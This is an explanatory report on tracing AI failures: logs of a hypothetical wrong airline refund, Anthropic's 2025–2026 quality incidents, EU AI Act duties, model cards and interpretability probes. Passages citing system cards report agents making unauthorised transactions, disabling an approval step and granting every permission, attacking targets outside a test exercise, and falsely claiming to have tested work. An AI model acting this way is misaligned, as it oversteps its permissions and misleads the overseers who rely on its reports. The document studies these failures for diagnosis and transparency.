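*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging rules, lists the usual contents of AI system logs: inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. To find the cause of a wrong refund, the airline would need a few more pieces of information, some of which it doesn't have.

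| Part of the log | What it could show about the $371 refund | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Whether the request was clear | Customer, airline and provider |
| The airline's instructions and retrieved policy pages | Whether the assistant had the current refund rule | Airline and provider |
| Tool calls and their results | Which day's exchange rate the assistant looked up | Airline, or the provider if the tool runs on its servers |
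| Model version and settings | Whether the errors began with an update | Airline in part, provider in full |
| Reasoning trace | The stated working | Provider, with at most a summary for the others on most products |
| Server and software that ran the model | Whether the errors came from one group of machines | Provider |
| Later corrections | Which refunds were wrong | Airline, and the customer for their own refund |

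The provider appears in most rows because the airline's instructions and the tool results are part of the model's input. How long the provider stores them depends on its contract with the airline. The developer Zechner (2025) points out that customers never had access to the results of tools that run on the provider's servers.

Some users have a much fuller record than the refund customer does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its sessions on the user's computer, and Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* presents a program that turns them into readable pages.

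Tool calls are especially useful because ordinary software records them as they happen. If the log shows that the assistant requested the exchange rate for 3 March, it did request that rate. A reasoning trace, by contrast, may describe a currency conversion that the assistant didn't use to get the amount it reported. But the log can't show whether the assistant used the rate correctly, unless a tool also did the arithmetic.

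### Finding the fault in 1,000 refunds

Suppose the airline has logs of 1,000 refunds, of which 10 were wrong, and sorts them by how the customer paid.

| Payment | Refunds | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currencies | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| One currency | 980 | 2 | 0.2% |

If the 10 errors fell at random among the 1,000 bookings, the 20 two-currency bookings would contain an average of 10 × 20/1,000 = 0.2 errors. The chance that they would contain eight or more is less than one in a trillion. Explanation A, under which half of the two-currency bookings fail, fits well, but it doesn't explain the other two errors. If the airline sent two-currency bookings to a clerk, it would remove most of the known errors, and the assistant would still handle 98% of bookings.

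The airline can then open the 20 logs, and might find that the assistant always looked up the rate for the day of the cancellation, when the rule requires the day of payment. If the airline updates its rates weekly, the two days will sometimes share a rate, and the refund will be right anyway. In that case, the assistant made the same mistake on all 20 bookings, and 12 refunds were right only by chance. The airline could not have learned this from the refund amounts alone.

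The logs might instead show that the assistant never looked up a rate, even for the refunds it got right. That would make explanation B more likely despite the cluster, because estimating rates can also cause errors mostly on rare bookings.

The low error rate in the second row is less certain than the high one in the first. Eight of the 20 refunds were definitely wrong, but the two errors among the other 980 are only the ones somebody noticed. Before trusting those refunds, the airline should recalculate a random sample of them. If it finds no errors in 300, the rule of three puts their error rate below about 1%.

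### Clusters that arise by chance

The airline tested currencies because it already suspected them. If it had suspected nothing in particular, it could have had a program search every combination of details in the log, but such a search will find clusters even if there is no pattern.

Suppose the log records 100 yes-or-no details about each booking, such as whether a child was travelling or the flight left on a Saturday, and each detail applies to about one booking in seven. There are 4,950 pairs of details, and a typical pair, such as a child travelling and a Saturday flight, applies to about 20 of the 1,000 bookings. Even if the 10 errors were random, about four pairs would each contain three or more errors. Each of those pairs would have an error rate of at least roughly 15%, against 1% overall, and someone could probably think of a plausible reason for the higher rate.

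After a search this large, eight errors in 20 bookings would be convincing but three would not, so the airline has to test the suspected slice on cases that played no part in the search. It can use next month's log if that contains another 20 such bookings and somebody checks the refunds. If the slice really fails 15% of the time, there is a 96% chance of at least one error among them. If the cluster was an accident and the true rate is 1%, the chance is 18%. Finding no errors would therefore favour an accident by about 21 to 1, while finding one or more would favour a real fault by about 5 to 1.

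With four suspected slices, the chance that at least one will produce another error by luck is 55%, so one month may not be enough. The airline could also create test bookings with the suspected features, as the office manager did with five two-currency trips.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A search like this works only if the log includes the feature the failures share. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, and none of them would have appeared in a user's own records.

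| Fault | Began | Known effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug could remove the most likely token from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Confirmed in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

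The first fault stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. Users who kept getting bad answers could easily have concluded that the model had become unreliable at everything, and asking again in the same conversation would have seemed to confirm it.

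Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A small fault is also hard to see in a test score. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of the otherwise correct answers among them wrong, the score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points.

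Three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together the complaints Anthropic received seemed to show random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them to a seemingly routine change made that day. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could open, particularly those users hadn't submitted as feedback.

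Anthropic credits users with helping to isolate the causes by reporting specific changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses. For instance, after engineers found the compiler bug in Haiku, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it and reversed the change for that model too. The company told users on 12 September that it had identified the causes, in a status page update titled *Model output quality* (2025). It published the full account five days later, six weeks after the first fault began.

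### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the models themselves had not changed, but the product around them had changed three times:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
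- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall result again looked like general decline. The second change caused an edge-case failure because it affected only sessions with a long pause. Someone who compared those sessions with uninterrupted ones could have found the pattern, but only if they had thought of pauses as a possible cause.

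PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes a complaint by that director, Laurenzo, who had "data mined months of logs" from complex engineering work in search of a cause and dated the decline to February. The first of Anthropic's three changes came later, so either the date was wrong or something else had also gone wrong.

A discussion on the forum Hacker News shows what the provider could add, and why a pattern found in old sessions needs testing on new ones. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who posts as bcherny, read five sessions that a user had submitted. The company's data showed that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while its answers on turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that stops the model from choosing how much to reason on each turn. The user tried it, kept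 getting poor results and concluded that it wasn't the answer. Another user said the setting had made a huge difference. These are only two informal reports, but in the first, the pattern that fitted the five old sessions did not hold on the user's new ones.

At first, Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults too, and its employees' use of the product did not reproduce them. The company found the effect of the instruction about short answers only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It again thanked users who had sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce.

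### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These are systems with sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and AI in products subject to EU safety law, covered by Annex I. The sensitive uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An airline's refund assistant probably belongs to neither group, so the airline could keep no logs of it without breaking these rules.

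Three articles set out the duties:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | Make it able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help identify risks and allow people to monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. The company that offers the finished AI system, which the Act calls the "provider"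 and which may not run the underlying model, might therefore comply without storing the exchange rate that its system looked up.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

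None of the three articles lets an affected person see a log. Authorities can obtain logs, and the amended Act allows the EU's AI Office, in cases within its remit, to order a company to retain data and give the office access to an AI system. The closest right an individual has is in Article 86 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), which lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not AI in products.

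artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. But the rules that define a high-risk system apply only from December 2027, so it's unclear how anyone could rely on it before then. An analysis by AlgoSoc adds that it applies only where people don't already have a right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which might get the refund customer part of the record of their own booking. It wouldn't get them the other 999.

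### Why a log may not settle the cause

A log records events, but people have to work out the cause. To check a suspected cause, engineers often replay the failure by running the same request again under the same conditions. To replay the wrong refund, the airline would need the same model version, instructions and settings, and the exchange rate from the log rather than today's. If the provider has retired that model, the airline can't replay the failure.

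Even a careful replay can succeed where the original failed, because of the random choice of tokens or how busy the servers are. The airline can replay the case several times, but its chance of seeing the fault depends on how often the fault appears. Five replays will miss a fault only 3% of the time if it affects half of all runs, but 90% of the time if it affects one run in 50.

Providers have the same difficulty, even though they have far better access. Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025 came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. In 2026, two unrelated experiments hid the bug that deleted old reasoning, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

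The number of logs is another obstacle. A clerk who spent five minutes on each refund would need more than 800 hours to read the logs of 10,000 refunds. A program can sort them in seconds, but only by details that someone decided to record, and it can't count errors that nobody has marked.

Logs can also miss mistakes by the people around the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from poor oversight. Suppose a clerk has to approve every large refund but clicks "approve" without looking. A log of the assistant's inputs and outputs would show the wrong amount but not the clerk's failure to check it. Recording how long each approval took could reveal the problem, though it would mean monitoring employees more closely.

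### Wider access and what it would cost

The airline could give each customer the log of their own refund, including the exchange rates, dates and rule version. It would have to remove anything that helps fraudsters. The customer could then see whether this refund used the wrong rate, but not whether other bookings were at risk. For that, they would need the comparison across 1,000 refunds, which contain other people's names, payments and travel plans. The airline could publish error rates for each kind of booking without exposing anyone, but customers would have to trust its choice of categories and its count of errors.

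Independent assessors could check that count. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) observe in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, that customers of a financial company that uses AI agents must now rely on the company's own description of those agents. They propose a standard profile for each agent, stating what it may do, under what conditions and with what controls. The company would first compile the evidence, then test the agent in its own systems. At the highest level, an outsider would repeat the tests. The evidence should be detailed enough for others to reconstruct the test runs.

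Such a profile for refunds might cover only bookings paid in one currency, which would warn the customer who paid in two. But it would need continual maintenance. Hsu and colleagues say that a new model, new tools or weaker controls can make a profile invalid, and that each combination of capabilities a company deploys needs its own. A profile describes how an agent performs under stated conditions, so it wouldn't explain why a particular refund was wrong.

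Telling users about changes would take much less effort. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information while a problem is happening, not an explanation weeks later. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the reported problems varied widely with the date and the parts of the product people used. With a dated list of changes, each user could have checked whether their own failures began after a change. Most changes do no harm, though, and in a long enough list some change will nearly always come shortly before a failure. A match in dates, like a slice found by searching, is therefore only a reason to test.

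## What do published limitations tell a user about a particular failure?

Suppose the airline has found the currency fault in its logs and puts a notice on its refund page: "The assistant gets about half of refunds wrong when the customer paid in two currencies." Anyone who paid that way would know to check the amount before accepting it. Tests, traces and logs can help reveal the same fault, but somebody has to look for it. Customers can learn in advance from a published limitation which bookings are at risk and how often the refunds are wrong.

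Many products carry a much vaguer warning that the system can make mistakes. That warning is true whether the assistant has trouble with currencies (explanation A), estimates every refund (explanation B) or made a chance error (explanation C), so it can't help a user choose between them.

### What a useful entry contains

To identify the cause of a failure, a customer also needs the error rate for the other bookings. Suppose the airline adds that it found errors in 0.2% of them. If the causes of those errors affect two-currency bookings equally, a wrong refund on a two-currency booking is about 250 times as likely to come from the currency fault as from those other causes (50% against 0.2%). If the error rate elsewhere were 10%, the currency fault would be only five times as likely.

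The second figure also guards against misplaced trust, because a customer who reads only about the currency fault may assume that everything else works.

A listed limitation can help even when it doesn't match the failure. A customer who paid in one currency and still got the wrong amount would know that the assistant has a fault other than the listed one.

### From model cards to system cards

Developers have had a format for such entries since 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it works. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still treats their paper as the baseline. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, such as by sex or skin type. A card of this kind for a face-recognition system might show that it does well on average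 but often fails on older women, so a user would know where this edge-case failure occurs and how often.

A system card covers the whole product, including the instructions, filters and tools around the model. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalising the idea, which rests on the view that risks arise in the system as a whole. Meta has published 22 such cards for general readers on systems behind Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards are long technical reports on new models, and much of their content covers dangerous abilities and misbehaviour.

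Companies have not always published model cards on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' limitations. The following April, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists one for it, dated June 2025.

### Two cards from September 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test for factual errors that used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations prone to errors. Users therefore learn that Astra improves on its predecessor, but not how often it will get an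 ordinary question wrong or which subjects to check.

The test also includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. In the chats that Potts and Sudhof studied, users did not comment on most failures.

The card is more specific about agents that overstep their instructions. In office tasks that OpenAI deliberately made tricky, Astra had a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions with its default instructions. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, a monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical minor cases. It also describes serious cases, including one in which a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval step. A programmer who found something similar could recognise it as a known kind of failure, but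 the refund customer could not do the same because none of these entries is about a miscalculated amount.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution concerns tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, some of which it never failed, but the same reasoning applies to any test that finds no failures.

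Another test in the card shows how much the instructions can affect how often a failure appears. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. A tester who ran only the second version 100 times would have had a 67% chance of seeing no such attack.

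In the "Known Limitations" section of *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind warns that the model may have "some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", and may sometimes be slow or use more tokens than usual. The most specific limitation is that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some subjects but only to January 2025 in others. The company doesn't name the subjects. If an airline changed its refund rule in mid-2025 and the model gave a user the old one, the user might suspect this limitation but couldn't confirm it.

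The section refers readers to the previous model's card for more information. The chain of references runs through five more Google DeepMind cards: *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and finally *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The last one repeats the general warning about hallucinations. None of the six limitations sections gives an error rate. Elsewhere in the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind mentions that the model may get worse over the course of a conversation, which a user could at least test.

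This table compares the main entries with the airline's invented notice:

| Source | Failure | Where it happens | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's notice | Wrong refund | Bookings paid in two currencies | About half |
| GPT-6 Astra | Factual errors | No subjects named | Measured only on conversations prone to errors |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised transactions | Office tasks with unclear instructions or complex permissions | 4.3% in deliberately hard tests |
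| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hallucinations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Outdated knowledge | After January 2025, in unnamed subjects | Not stated |

Google DeepMind gives much more detail about dangerous abilities. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it describes what testers found in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether the model reached a set threshold. A company can reasonably put more work into failures that could kill people than into wrong refunds, but this part of the card does little to help a user understand an ordinary mistake.

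Other documents fall between these two. Google Cloud lists "edge cases" among the limitations of its Gemini products and defines them as unusual situations that the training data doesn't represent well. Customers can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a two-currency booking is an edge case.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers ordinary failures in separate sections on factual errors, false premises, missing context and lazy investigation. In one example, Claude said it had tested work from end to end when it hadn't. The sections group failures by what the model did, which makes it easier to recognise a failure afterwards than to predict which request will cause one.

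### How auditors score the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. Seven submitted reports on a leading model, and the index team wrote reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed in 2025, so these drops don't reflect changes in openness alone. The index assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which are now old.

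Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the middle. The index team suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index also found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were much more open than the rest. Business buyers may be better able to demand information than a person using a free chatbot.

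Mamirov and colleagues automated the scoring. For each of 50 models, their program searched the web for public documents, and three language models classified the information on each topic by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole process cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

Some of the largest gaps were in topics that matter to ordinary users. Documenting hallucinations is worth 4 of the 100 points. The 50 models together lost 124 of the 200 points available for this, so the average score was 38%. For documenting deceptive behaviour, it was 26%.

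xAI tied for last in one audit and placed in the top group in the other. The audits used different criteria and may have looked at different models, since the index assessed Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues' review of leading developers' cards covered Grok 4.1. The language models that did the scoring may also have been generous, and the paper describes no check of their judgments against human ones. A developer's total score is therefore a poor guide to how well it documents any particular topic.

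Neither audit tests whether a user could match a failure to a listed limitation. Mamirov and colleagues' scoring table has no item for known limitations. The closest items are hallucinations and unsuitable uses, together worth 7 points. A long section on hallucinations could earn full marks without naming any kind of question the model tends to get wrong. The researchers also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

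### What EU law will require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a notice like the airline's. A company that offers a high-risk system will have to supply instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A sentence about two-currency bookings would fit well under such a rule. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups of people.

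Like the logging duties, the article will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, and probably won't cover a refund assistant. Even where it applies, the instructions go to the deployer, such as a bank that uses a system to assess loans. The article doesn't require the bank to pass them on to an applicant it turned down. It also doesn't settle how specifically the company must describe the circumstances, and a warning such as "unusual inputs may reduce accuracy" is too vague to help anyone identify a fault.

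### Why a good card can still miss the failure

A developer can list only the faults it knows about. OpenAI has no particular reason to test refunds on two-currency bookings, and the fault may lie in the airline's instructions, which OpenAI didn't write. Some faults begin only after release, like the server problems that affected Claude in August 2025. The lack of a matching entry is therefore weak evidence against an edge-case failure.

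An average can also hide a high rate of the failure a user cares about. In OpenAI's office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended outcome 18.8% of the time, but the rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 0.4% for getting round restrictions. A company choosing an agent to make payments would greatly underestimate the risk of unauthorised transactions if it relied on the overall figure.

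Those rates are without the instructions that OpenAI normally gives its agents on when to ask for approval. With them, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. An airline that writes its own instructions could get a rate outside these ranges. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a car. On this view, the airline needs a card for its own assistant, because only the airline can test the model together with its refund rules and exchange-rate database.

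Cards can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release and had to revise the card. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it found that a wrong setting had affected them. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a model can change while keeping its name. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise their documentation, even after major updates.

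Finally, users have to find the card and read it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards they examined. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a reader who knows where to look in one card may have to search the next. Few customers are likely to read a card over a $41 refund, and many won't know which model the airline uses.

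### Living documents and failure registers

A developer can address some of these problems by updating the card after publication. OpenAI and Anthropic both put a dated list of changes at the front of theirs, so a returning reader can see what is new. Updates can also make a limitation more precise. An early version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives March 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. A later version adds that the cutoff is January 2025 in some subjects. Someone who had read only the early version could have attributed an outdated answer to chance.

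Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose going further. Public catalogues already give each known security flaw in ordinary software a number, called a CVE, so anyone can look up which products have it. The researchers would give safety hazards in AI systems similar numbers and record them in a continually updated system card, in a form that programs can read. The airline's software could then look up new entries for its model and alert staff, which would matter more than whether customers read the card.

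For the currency fault, an entry might give the affected version of the assistant, the kind of booking, the error rates for those bookings and for others, and whether the airline had fixed the fault. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe their numbers mainly as a way to communicate flaws that developers have fixed, but a list of unfixed flaws would be more useful to the customer.

AI failures are also harder to catalogue than most software flaws. A security researcher can usually show that a flaw exists by triggering it again. A wrong refund may not recur, so whoever runs the register would have to repeat each reported case several times and test similar ones before adding an entry, or the register would fill with chance errors. Even with this testing, it would miss mistakes that nobody had noticed, as OpenAI's collection of flagged conversations does.

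A long register could also mislead people. Suppose it lists 50 features that have caused trouble, each found in 2% of bookings. If the features occur independently, about 64% of bookings will have at least one. Most customers with a wrong refund would then find an entry that seemed to explain it, whatever the real cause. Listing the error rate for each feature would help them judge, because a feature with a 50% failure rate is much more likely to be responsible than one with a 2% rate.

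Publishing some faults would also invite abuse. If the assistant overpaid on a certain kind of booking, dishonest customers could learn from the entry how to get more than the airline owed them. The airline would have to fix the fault, or send those bookings to a clerk, before publishing the entry.

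## Can tools that read a model's internals tell the two apart?

Tests, traces and logs can reveal a fault only when it affects what the model writes or does. Interpretability researchers study the inside of the network instead. If their methods worked perfectly, an engineer could see whether the refund assistant applies the refund rule or estimates, without waiting for a second wrong refund.

### Finding a step and changing it

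A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, are rarely easy to interpret one at a time because each usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that appear whenever a certain concept does, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million features, and used it to diagram the steps behind each answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

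A diagram of a stand-in model may not match the real one, so the researchers checked it by changing the real model's activations. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is similar to pasting a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari to test an image classifier, except that the researchers changed the network's activations instead of its input.

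### Which sums will fail

The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

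The two accounts predict different mistakes. If the rough estimate had been 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, so the answer would have been off by ten. A poor estimate could cause this error on any sum, including one with nothing to carry, where the school method gives no reason to expect it.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't test which sums the model gets wrong, but Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested this in some small models in *The Lookahead Limitation*. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to choose the first digit before working out the others. The researchers proposed that it looks only one digit ahead to predict a carry. For 147 + 293, that is enough, because the middle digits add to 13. For 147 + 255, they add to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits, which the model would ignore.

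To check, they built five sets of 100 sums. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with the first digit in only two sets, those in which the middle digits added up to 9. One of these sets contained sums such as 256 + 142, which involve no carrying and would be among the easiest by the school method.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that this shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured. That match is weaker evidence, because the calculation treats all totals from adding two digits as equally likely. The most common total is 9, so the figure should be about 95%. Mistral's accuracy of 94.6% fits this, but Gemma's 97.1% suggests that it did better than guessing on the difficult sums.

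These errors come from a shortcut that never fully works out the carry. A user who noticed them would probably call them an edge case, which is a good description for sums of two numbers, where the shortcut is unreliable for only one of the 19 possible middle-digit totals. With four numbers, it is unreliable for nine of 37. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict this increase before trying any longer sums.

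Knowing the mechanism can also reduce the testing needed. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model built to do addition. Researchers checked its internal steps against the edge cases it has to handle. With five-digit numbers, the rarest case is a carry that runs through every digit, as in 55555 + 44445. A random test would include this case only about once every 50,000 sums (0.002%). The approach depends on knowing all the edge cases in advance, which is much easier for addition than for the questions an airline's customers might ask.

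### One mechanism behind many errors

Some errors that look unrelated may have the same cause. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too, apparently at random.

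This mechanism can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the relevant facts. For example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer.

Suppose a model attributes the wrong paper to one person, and gives the wrong birthplace for another and the wrong employer for a third. If this mechanism caused all three seemingly separate mistakes, they belong to one group of errors, on questions about people whose names the model recognises but about whom it knows little. The user could then check answers about minor public figures and worry less about very famous ones.

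The evidence for such a broad slice is limited. The Karpathy answer was a single natural example, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect. Turning up the features for unknown names also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the account is incomplete.

The researchers also found the model fitting a calculation to an answer. They asked it to multiply by 5 a cosine it couldn't calculate, and mentioned in the prompt that a person had got 4 as the answer. The diagram showed the model working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. When the problem was an easier one, a square root, the diagram showed the model actually calculating it. The same kind of evidence could show whether the refund assistant used the wrong exchange rate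 or guessed $371 and chose a rate to fit.

### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

People need training to read diagrams of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to turn activations directly into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

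Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. The idea that the user was not a native English speaker appeared repeatedly in the tool's descriptions. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed the word to "champagne" to see if it was the cause, but the reply was still in Russian. These findings led them to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original languages.

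Someone who saw only these replies could have mistaken them for random glitches or a separate fault in each language. The tool gave the researchers a lead, but much stronger evidence came from the training data, which only the provider could search.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes another case from this research. A rigged software tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 answered 491, which it had calculated to be correct, and didn't mention the difference. An engineer who saw only the log could easily have blamed a copying error.

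The descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

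### Predicting errors from internal values

A warning could be useful even if nobody can explain the error. The usual tool for producing one is a probe, which is a formula for scoring activations. Researchers fit the formula to known outcomes, as they did to find the internal accuracy signal behind stated confidence.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tested probes on an agent that uses live websites. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and had to choose each action from a list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything.

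The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, so out of 1,000 actions, the number of bad ones would fall from 326 to about 96. But much of the effect disappeared when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently. The researchers were also much less able to explain the failure than to predict it. When they looked for the parts of the network responsible, the best change they found to those parts fixed only 8.9% of the errors.

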